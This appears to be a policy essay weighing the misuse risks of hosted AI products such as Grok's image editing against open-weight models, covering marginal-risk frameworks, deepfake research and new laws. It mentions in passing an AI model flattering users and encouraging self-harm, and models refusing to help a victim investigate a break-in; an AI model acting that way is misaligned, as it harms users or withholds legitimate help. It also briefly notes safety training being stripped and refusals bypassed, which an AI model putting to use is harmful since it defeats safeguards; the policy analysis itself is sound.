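Tracking misuse after people lose access to a product might show how much harm it added, even if incident counts can't. Suppose people make 10,000 abusive images a month with a product, and then its owner withdraws it. If they then make 3,000 more a month with other tools than they did before, the product had been adding 7,000 a month. If they make 10,000 more, the product had only attracted misuse that would have happened anyway.

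Researchers have studied something similar for websites that host sexual deepfakes. In February 2018 Reddit banned a deepfake community with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes. MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025 after a company it depended on cut off service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent.

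Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid advertising them. They estimated what would have happened without the vote and the closure. For each section with sexual fakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had followed the same path since November 2024. They then measured how far the fakes section departed from that average up to the end of September 2025. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they did the same for the other sections and ranked the results.

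| Section | Average difference in weekly posts | Rank by size of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, AI and fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity clearly rose in three of the five sections, with no clear change in the other two. Site A also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week. On 4chan, 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts were requests for sexual fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity from one site to another without reducing it.

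There is good evidence that sexual fakes did not decline on these sites, but weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused the increase. On site A the rise began in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. Migration also can't easily explain the size of the increase. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and site A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier at the end, and people who moved may have posted more. But better image generators would also have increased AI fakes without affecting the other sections, and the study can't rule that out.

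The study also did not test how well the law works once platforms have to obey it. The act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but that requirement took effect only in May 2026, after the study's data end.

In spring 2025 Civitai banned models and pictures based on real people. 404 Media found that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai, so about one in seven may have reappeared on Hugging Face, though the two counts use different definitions. Users may also have uploaded copies to other sites. The re-uploads show that the files survived, but not how many people kept using them.

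If a company withdraws a closed model, its users have no copy to share and have to find another tool. By contrast, people who posted on MrDeepFakes lost an audience but kept their software, and Civitai's users could save a banned model and share it again. Closed-model users who can't run open weights need another hosted product or an app. They may switch within minutes if one is easy to find, but otherwise many casual users will probably give up.

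The people in these studies also differ from the crowd that used Grok. They had already sought out a sexual forum, and many were making or requesting fakes there. People who were only following a trend on X might be less likely to look for another tool.

If using a product gave people the idea of misusing it, even a perfect record of which tools they moved to afterwards would understate how much misuse the product added. Someone who first used Grok to undress a classmate in a photograph and later moved to an undressing app would look like a person who would have used such an app anyway, but without Grok he might never have started.

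### What a fair comparison would look like

A randomised trial could separate the effect of open weights from the effect of an easy interface. Researchers would give people with similar skills the same tasks and randomly assign each person an open or a closed model, with either a plain or a polished interface. The models would have to be equally capable, so the researchers could use one open model throughout and let the "closed" groups reach it only through a server with safeguards.

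Suppose these shares of people finish a task:

| | Plain interface | Polished interface |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 20% | 85% |
| Closed weights | 30% | 90% |

The polished interface raises success by 60 to 65 percentage points, while closing the weights changes it by 5 to 10. A trial could detect the interface's effect with a few dozen people in each group. It would need about 290 people in each of the two groups with success rates of 20% and 30% to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

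The tasks would have to be harmless substitutes, such as forging a receipt from an invented shop or adding a hat to a picture of a consenting adult. Ordinary safeguards might not block a hat, so the researchers could add a filter that does and see who rewords the request, who looks for a way around the filter and who gives up. They would also need to record how long people took and have judges rate the results without knowing which tool produced them.

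Such a trial can't measure how many people would want to misuse a tool, which requires studying real launches and withdrawals. A company could introduce a new editing feature in randomly chosen countries first. If abusive fakes rose from 100 to 150 a week in those countries and from 100 to 110 elsewhere, the feature would have added about 40 a week. The company would have to avoid changing anything else at the same time, unlike xAI, which introduced its paywall and new filters within a week of each other.

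The count must cover fakes from every tool, or people switching tools could look like a change in total harm. Since nobody can trace every fake, it would be better to survey a random sample of pupils every few months about whether anyone had made a sexual fake of them. The answers wouldn't depend on a company's logs or a watermark, though the surveys would miss victims who never found out. The surveys would need to start well before a product's launch or withdrawal, so companies would have to tell the researchers their plans in advance.

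## Do marginal-risk frameworks overlook hosted products?

Officials deciding on a model's release can't wait for randomised trials, so they have to reason from incomplete evidence. The usual approach since 2024 has been to estimate marginal risk. Researchers developed this approach to assess open-weight models, and it leads analysts to treat closed products mainly as a baseline for comparison.

### Six steps for judging an open model

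Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted the method from computer security. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. An analyst who follows the method takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
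2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed all six steps.

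| Misuse | Did the study show that open models added risk? |
|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | No. It didn't examine whether AI-written emails got past existing defences. |
| Cyberattacks | No. It didn't compare open models with the internet or with closed models. |
| Disinformation | No. It showed that content would be cheaper to make, but not that it would work. |
| Biological weapons | No. It didn't compare open models with the internet or test closed models' safeguards. |
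| Voice-cloning scams | Partly. It discussed openness but made few direct comparisons. |
| NCII | Partly. It linked the growth of undressing services to open models but didn't compare them with closed models or Photoshop. |
| CSAM | Yes. Realistic computer-made images had been rare on offenders' forums, and most of the computer-made material came from Stable Diffusion. |

A study with a gap can't show that open models add risk, but they may still add some. Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps themselves for two narrower threats. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk, because attackers already had tools for this and no criminal was known to have succeeded with an open model. Their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, which GLM-5.3 has since put in dispute.

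They found considerable marginal risk for altered sexual images. Once someone had tuned a model to produce sexual images of a particular person, others could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Many image models also ran on an iPhone, so preventing their spread was not feasible.

### From a research paper to release policy

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought marginal risk into policy with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report on open-weight models that President Biden had ordered. NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

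The *Background* chapter of NTIA's report sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models with fewer than 10 billion weights. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights people can already download.

NTIA did not apply the second condition strictly. It found that open models had increased the risk of sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery, the clearest harm in its report. Its main example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million weights, so strictly applying its own definition would have excluded this harm. NTIA said it was extrapolating from smaller models.

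More than two years later, researchers from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the open-model developer that makes GLM-5.3, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They recommend assessing an open model as it could be after an attacker retrains it, and setting a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than in hosted ones.

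They also recommend measuring each open release against existing tools and closed models. A release that surpasses the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One well below the closed frontier would need only simplified tests and self-governance. These rules would usually have spared Z.ai the heaviest requirements, because its models have trailed the closed frontier.

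### A comparison made in one direction

When closed models are the baseline, their misuse counts as existing risk. NTIA, for example, treated the misuse of a closed product as a reason to worry less about open weights. It noted that a proprietary model produced the cloned Biden voice in the New Hampshire calls, then reasoned that open models might not make political deepfakes much more common because people could already produce them with closed models.

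In the earlier notation, NTIA was estimating H(both) − H(closed), the harm that open weights add. In the example of the invented firm with the forged receipts, that difference was $300 out of $8,300, so an analyst would be right to call it low. The hosted generator added $6,300, but none of the six steps requires calculating that figure.

The result also depends on how careful the closed provider is. Suppose the generator's owner adds filters that cut the firm's annual forgery losses from $8,000 to $1,000 when only the generator is available. The firm would still lose $2,000 with only the open model available, and would now lose $2,600 with both. The open model's marginal risk would rise from $300 to $1,600, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Conversely, a company that weakens its filters lowers the marginal risk of its open competitors, which makes them look safer.

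For someone deciding whether to release weights, $300 or $1,600 is still the right figure, because it measures what the release would change. But a policymaker who sees only that figure might focus mostly on the smaller part of the problem.

All three texts cover part of this. Kapoor and colleagues let an analyst choose other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and caution against assuming that closed releases are "intrinsically more safe". They gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and the open Llama 2, and both found the flaw. NTIA writes that governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models, and it recommends audits for both. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people have misused closed models through their user interfaces. But none of the texts explains how to estimate how much harm a new feature of a hosted product would add.

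There are reasons for omitting hosted products. Biden's order asked NTIA about open weights, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a broader one. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that people already expect closed models to meet product-safety standards, while it is unclear who is responsible for the safety of open models.

Open models can also escape scrutiny. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one had undergone all four kinds of evaluation they recommend, and most had undergone none.

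### Grok and Wan, step by step

The six steps can work for a hosted product if the analyst considers a world without the feature instead of a world without open models. The table applies them to image editing by the @Grok account and to Wan, Alibaba's open video model, using evidence from earlier sections.

| Step | Image editing by @Grok | Wan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | X users with no technical skill sexualize strangers' photographs in public | Hobbyists and app makers produce sexual videos of real people |
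| 2. Existing risk | Undressing apps and open image models, which people had to look for | Undressing apps, face-swapping tools and older open video models |
| 3. Existing defences | The effort of finding a tool, and X's system for reporting abuse | Websites' rules, and the 24 gigabytes of graphics memory that Wan 2.1 needs |
| 4. Marginal risk | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, some of which people would have made with other tools | The most popular open model for explicit video on Reddit, but nobody has estimated the harm without it |
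| 5. Ease of defence | xAI could restrict the feature for everyone at once | Alibaba can't change downloaded copies, though websites can stop hosting modified versions |
| 6. Uncertainty | How many people had consented, and where users went afterwards | How many videos people made, and whether another open model would have served as well |

For Grok, a review before launch would have been most useful at the third step. Undressing apps had already shown that many people wanted such pictures. Most women on X had been protected because few users went looking for an app, and Grok's feature removed that protection.

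However, a review in April 2025, when the account began offering edits, could easily have missed the scale of what followed, because the better image model and Musk's promotion came later. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to repeat their tests after any important change to a model's training, tools or release method. For a hosted product, a new button or a change in price can matter as much as those changes.

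The comparison doesn't produce an overall ranking. The evidence of added harm in step 4 is stronger for Grok, but Wan is much harder to defend against in step 5. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Any restriction on Wan's weights would also affect people who use it to make ordinary videos. X's users would have lost little if the @Grok account had refused to undress strangers in images.

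### Why single out open weights?

The case for concentrating on open weights rests on four claims: developers can't undo a release, users can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor private use, and only a few people are needed to cause the worst harms.

The clearest difference between open-weight models and hosted products is that releasing weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back. Withdrawing an open model isn't entirely impossible, though. NTIA notes that the largest ones tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work.

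A company's ability to withdraw a product also doesn't protect anyone until the company uses that ability. xAI began blocking requests for Grok's public account to undress people in pictures about eight months after the press first reported them, and X can't recall the pictures people saved in the meantime.

How much irreversibility matters depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long it lasts. Suppose a hosted product adds 10,000 harmful images a day until its owner fixes it after 15 days, and an open model adds 100 a day indefinitely. The open model would take 1,500 days, or about four years, to match the product's 150,000 images. By then people would probably have moved to newer models, so withdrawing the old one would prevent little. Irreversibility is a greater problem for a model that would still be dangerous years later, such as one that gave sound advice on making a pathogen.

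Safeguards on open models are cheap to remove. NTIA's *Public Safety* cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Tse and colleagues add that once one skilled team publishes a stripped model, ordinary users can download and run it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be harder to undo. *Open Technical Problems* describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents. Even a filtered model can use dangerous information that a user supplies.

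The usual reply is that people bypass closed models' safeguards too, but Grok and Nano Banana Pro illustrate a simpler objection, which is that users have few safeguards to bypass when a company barely restricts its product. The company can still add safeguards later, whereas Alibaba can't add them to existing copies of Wan. Open weights can also help people bypass closed products' safeguards. According to NTIA, a technique for getting past Llama 2's refusals also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

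The argument from monitoring has a similar weakness, because monitoring only helps if the provider acts on what it sees. X could see the pictures from Grok's public account, as could everyone else. Misuse can also be hard to tell from legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program. Running a model on one's own hardware can hide misuse, but the same privacy lets a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another company. Still, Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group through monitoring.

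Biology is the best example for the claim about a few attackers. In the July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If a handful of people could cause a pandemic, the number of casual users a product attracts would hardly matter. But this argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and Amodei calls open models without them a public good. It is not a reason to focus on open weights when the concern is sexual images, where the total harm grows with the number of users.

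Together, the four claims justify special rules for open models that could help someone carry out a rare but catastrophic attack. For more common misuse, the first three claims describe what a closed provider can do, but the harm depends on whether the provider does it.

### Baselines that move

NTIA's third condition creates another problem, which also applies to hosted products. Once a developer releases a model's weights, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next release. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, an assessor might approve every one as a small change, even though together they raise the risk by 63%.

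A developer can choose a convenient baseline without saying anything false. For example, OpenAI's specially trained biology version of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. A later developer could compare its own model with that version, find a similar difference and call the increase modest, even though its model would be about twice as far above R1 as OpenAI's was.

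Companies' own safety rules can have the same effect. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions make a sudden, large drop in standards less likely. But if several companies had such a clause, each could cite the previous company's concession to justify its own, and each change might look too small to matter.

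Measuring every release from a fixed date would show the total increase, but could exaggerate what blocking a single release would achieve. In the example of ten releases, blocking the last one would avoid only about 8 of the 63 percentage points, because the other nine models would still be available. An assessor needs the marginal figure to judge one release and the cumulative figure to judge whether the rules are working. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. NTIA also warns that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

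The baseline of existing risk can rise with hosted products as well. A company planning a photo editor could argue that it adds little risk because undressing apps already exist, and a competitor could then cite that editor to make the same argument. But the baseline can also fall. If a company tightens its filters, competitors can no longer cite its lax ones, whereas a developer of open weights can't remove an old model from the comparison.

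### The dispute of July 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the general argument over open weights became a public fight after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position against open-model advocates. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Days later, OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

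Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists more than 200 signatories. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also say closed models can be breached, misused or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms and don't want closed systems to be assumed safer.

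This argument is similar to the one against a one-sided baseline, but the signatories use it to defend open models and don't propose any check on the risk a closed product adds.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and increase competition. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he thought that whether the weights were open was irrelevant to that danger. He wanted tests to establish whether open models carry a greater risk of misuse, rather than having anyone decide this in advance.

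The mandatory tests he proposed would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They would apply equally to open and closed models, but they would probably not have revealed the problem with Grok's image editing, which came from putting an image editor with weak filters inside a social network.

Some researchers reject the choice between open and closed models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Beyond the Binary* that demonstrated safety should determine how openly a developer releases a model, rather than ideology or commercial pressure. It pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. But it applied this test to opening the weights, which it said a developer should do only with credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks.

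Tse and colleagues likewise offer developers several intermediate options, including hosting a model through an API while they decide whether to release its weights. In both proposals, keeping the weights closed is the cautious choice. That makes sense for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but if a model can turn photographs of strangers into fake nudes, launching it as a hosted product inside a large social network may be more dangerous than releasing its weights.

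## What should release policy require of hosted products?

Most AI safety rules apply when a developer trains or releases a powerful new model, but xAI added Grok's image editing to an existing service. A company could obey nearly all of those rules and still launch a similar feature without any outside check.

### What triggers a review

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of that size or a substantially modified one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which has the same revenue threshold, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will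 be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A new button on an existing product is not a new model under SB 53. The harm would also have to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Grok's users harmed a great many people, but one at a time, so the harm doesn't meet that definition regardless of the total number of victims.

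The EU's AI Act also starts from the model or system. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies outside the EU, according to the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The strictest duties for general-purpose models usually begin at 10²⁵ training calculations. Below that level, a developer who publishes the weights under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the paperwork. Publishing weights therefore reduces a developer's duties under this law, whereas it is a reason for more scrutiny under marginal-risk frameworks.

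The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. X has published three annual reports, and none of them assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. One of the reports called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

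A rule that names the features in advance would leave a company less room to decide which ones need review. It could require a review before a company lets users alter a real person's image or voice, publishes a generator's output automatically to an audience, or makes either feature free. The list would have to be short, because large companies change their products every week and nobody could review every change.

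### Europe's ban on undressing tools

The EU now bans some AI systems based on what they can do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent.

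A company breaks the law if it supplies a tool intended for this purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and the tool's design or "user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and repeatable. Adding an editing button could therefore put a company in breach even if the model stays the same.

The ban would still have missed much of what Grok produced in January. It covers pictures of partly nude people only if the pictures reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, and many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear.

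It is less clear whether the ban covers private users. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish commentary, says that it extends to private individuals who make such images. But the AI Act exempts people from its duties on users when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons, and the amendment did not change that exemption. A pupil who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is more likely to break national criminal law than the AI Act.

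Open-source tools get no general exemption from the bans. Alexandersson notes that someone who adapts an open model to undress people and offers it as a finished system can be liable, but that it isn't obvious whether sharing the weights alone makes someone liable. The regulation applies to foreseeable misuse that needs no "significant technical modification", so the developer of a model that others must retrain before it makes nudes may not be liable. A developer's duties after reports of misuse also depend on how it released the system.

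Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, on the ban's first day the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

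That same morning, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test can't show what the sites would do with a real person's photograph, but most seemed to rely on users confirming that they had consent. At least two sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

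### Investigations and other laws

Regulators have been slow to reach decisions about Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. By mid-October it was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Because X had fixed gaps in its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints.

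Ofcom can't quickly order a platform to change a feature. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in an October letter to a parliamentary committee (*Online Safety Act*) that Ofcom has to go to court to restrict a service, even in an urgent case. Griffiths suggested a power to require interim action when the risk is serious. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster by blocking Grok in January, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports, but the blocks also cut off lawful users.

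The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December, and a similar case suggests it could take years. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and did not reach a preliminary finding about scam advertisements, some of them made with AI, until 3 December 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions a possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but Meta can still contest the finding.

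Grok kept operating in the United States in January with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). The federal Take It Down Act covers the publication and removal of intimate images, but not the tools that make them. Lawyers typically read "intimate" to mean nude, so the act may not cover a bikini picture.

Minnesota went further and prohibited website operators and software developers from letting users realistically add nudity to a photograph of an identifiable person. The penalty was $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law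 barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) adds that xAI has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's blocks.

| Law | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois audit law | In force; from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Model developers |
| EU ban on undressing tools | In force since 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply the tools, and professional users |
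| EU Digital Services Act | X investigation open in December 2026 | Platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom was deciding X's case in October 2026 | Platforms |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creates an offence of making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Users |
| UK bill on tools for making child abuse images | Close to becoming law in March 2026 | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one |
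| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty since May 2026 | Users who publish images, and platforms |
| Minnesota's ban | On hold since October 2026 | Website operators, software developers and others |

The British bill targets modified open models most directly. According to IWF, no US federal law explicitly criminalised such tools in March 2026, and the EU was still negotiating a similar offence.

### Checks before a feature reaches everyone

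A company can find a feature's worst problems cheaply by testing it before launch. Testers send the requests an abuser would send and count how many succeed. The Reuters reporters showed with just 55 requests that Grok usually complied, and they used their own photographs to avoid violating anyone else's privacy.

A small test can expose an unsafe product but can't prove that a product is safe. If all 55 requests had failed, the true success rate could still have been about 5%. At that rate, a product that receives a million such requests would produce about 50,000 abusive images.

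The law makes it hard to test whether a product can generate child sexual abuse material, because making it is a crime even for a test. Britain has moved to let authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models for this risk. The EU's ban also allows such testing where national law provides a defence.

A staged rollout limits the harm from whatever the testers miss. The company offers the feature to a small share of users, watches what they do, and then expands the rollout or stops it. If the earlier hypothetical product, which added 10,000 harmful images a day, were first tried with 1% of users, it would add about 100 a day, or about 700 in a week, enough for reviewers to notice a problem.

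There is little evidence on how much harm staged rollouts prevent, and a small trial could miss a craze like the one on X. A trial also helps only if the company acts on what it learns, which xAI was slow to do. A review rule should therefore require the company to state beforehand what result would stop the rollout. The main drawback of staging for legitimate users is a delay.

### Limits on what people can make

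Limits on editing images of real people have the best evidence behind them, since xAI's filter was probably a main reason that sexualized pictures became a much smaller share of the @Grok account's output. The European Union lists other options, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking each output before the user sees it.

Filters also block harmless work. In the earlier hypothetical, a chatbot's users made 200 million images, of which 100,000 were harmful. A filter that caught 95% of the harmful images but wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block 95,000 harmful images and about 2 million harmless ones.

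Applying the filter only to the risky feature would block fewer harmless images. Suppose 10 million of the images were edits of people's photographs, and these included 90,000 of the harmful ones. Filtering only those edits would stop 85,500 harmful images and about 99,000 harmless ones. Compared with filtering every image, it would miss 9,500 more harmful images but block about 1.9 million fewer harmless ones. Some people whose edits were blocked would have good reasons for making them, such as trying on clothes or creating satire. The EU's ban exempts clothing and medical applications that have the depicted person's explicit consent, or that don't reveal intimate parts.

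AlgorithmWatch (2026), which studies the effects of automated systems on society, considers it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that users can't get around a safeguard. The EU has a more achievable standard. It requires safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and it requires the company to correct reported failures.

### Identity checks, rate limits and monitoring

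Identity checks can apply to the user or to the person in the picture. Checking users makes abusers easier to trace and may deter some people. But X collected subscribers' card details through its paywall, and Grok still made sexualized pictures for them. Identifying users does little to prevent abuse if the product allows it. Checks on users also expose ordinary people to data leaks and exclude those without documents or bank cards.

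Checking that the person depicted has consented targets the harm more directly. A tick box does almost nothing to verify consent, since anyone can tick it. Among the voice-cloning products Consumer Reports assessed, the most effective check required the speaker to record a consent statement. A photo-editing product could require a live selfie that matches the uploaded face. That would stop most people from editing photos of strangers, but it would also require the company to collect face data and prevent harmless edits of family photographs. The company could require the selfie only when an edit removes clothing.

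Rate limits mostly restrict heavy users. Suppose that in one month 900 people would make 5 abusive images each and another 100 would make 200 each, for a total of 24,500. A monthly cap of 20 images per person would cut the total to 6,500, a fall of 73%, without affecting the 900. A pupil who wants one fake of a classmate would never reach the cap. Grok's free image tool already had daily limits during the surge, so limits alone weren't enough. Rate limits don't reduce users' privacy, and professionals who need more images can pay for them.

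Monitoring works better when an abuser has to return many times, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected. A single fake nude may do its harm before anyone looks at the log. Monitoring also needs staff. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Provenance marks can help investigators trace a picture to a service, but they don't stop anyone from making it.

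Of these measures, monitoring intrudes most on users' privacy, because the company may read or scan conversations about illness, work or sex. Companies could reduce the intrusion by keeping logs briefly and letting staff read only conversations that software has flagged. But keeping logs briefly would make it harder to investigate a complaint that arrives months later.

### Withdrawal and restricted access

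A company can withdraw a hosted product from every user at once, which no one can do with an open model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Every lawful user lost access too, and better identity checks would have let Anthropic keep serving many of them.

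Companies can also offer different versions of a product to different people. After restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Most of the evidence that restricted access works concerns the flaws defenders found with Mythos Preview. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented, and in hacking, defenders keep their head start only until open models catch up.

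Restricted access is unfair to people whom the company doesn't recognise as legitimate. A large bank with security staff can prove its legitimacy more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software or a small laboratory in a poor country. The victim of an attack may also need the unrestricted version immediately, as Hugging Face did in July when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in. An appeals process with a deadline of hours rather than weeks would reduce that problem.

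This approach doesn't suit undressing tools. Many people have a good reason to study hacking or viruses, but hardly anyone needs to generate a nude image of a stranger, so a company loses little by blocking it for everyone.

### What developers of open weights can do

A developer who plans to publish weights has to do most of the safety work before release. Filtering the training data seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes filters that greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it reports less success with narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering could stop a model from helping to attack computers while leaving it able to help defend them, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge. The developer may also learn only after an expensive training run that a filter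 has failed, and then have to start again.

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough retraining can undo any such protection, so developers can only make tampering slow and expensive. That could still deter casual users until someone skilled shares an altered copy.

A developer can measure the remaining risk by altering the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this sensible but note that OpenAI judged its own results against its own rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that tighten as models become more capable, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to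 verified users for approved purposes. A single leak would defeat that restriction, so it would suit a few trusted laboratories better than thousands of customers.

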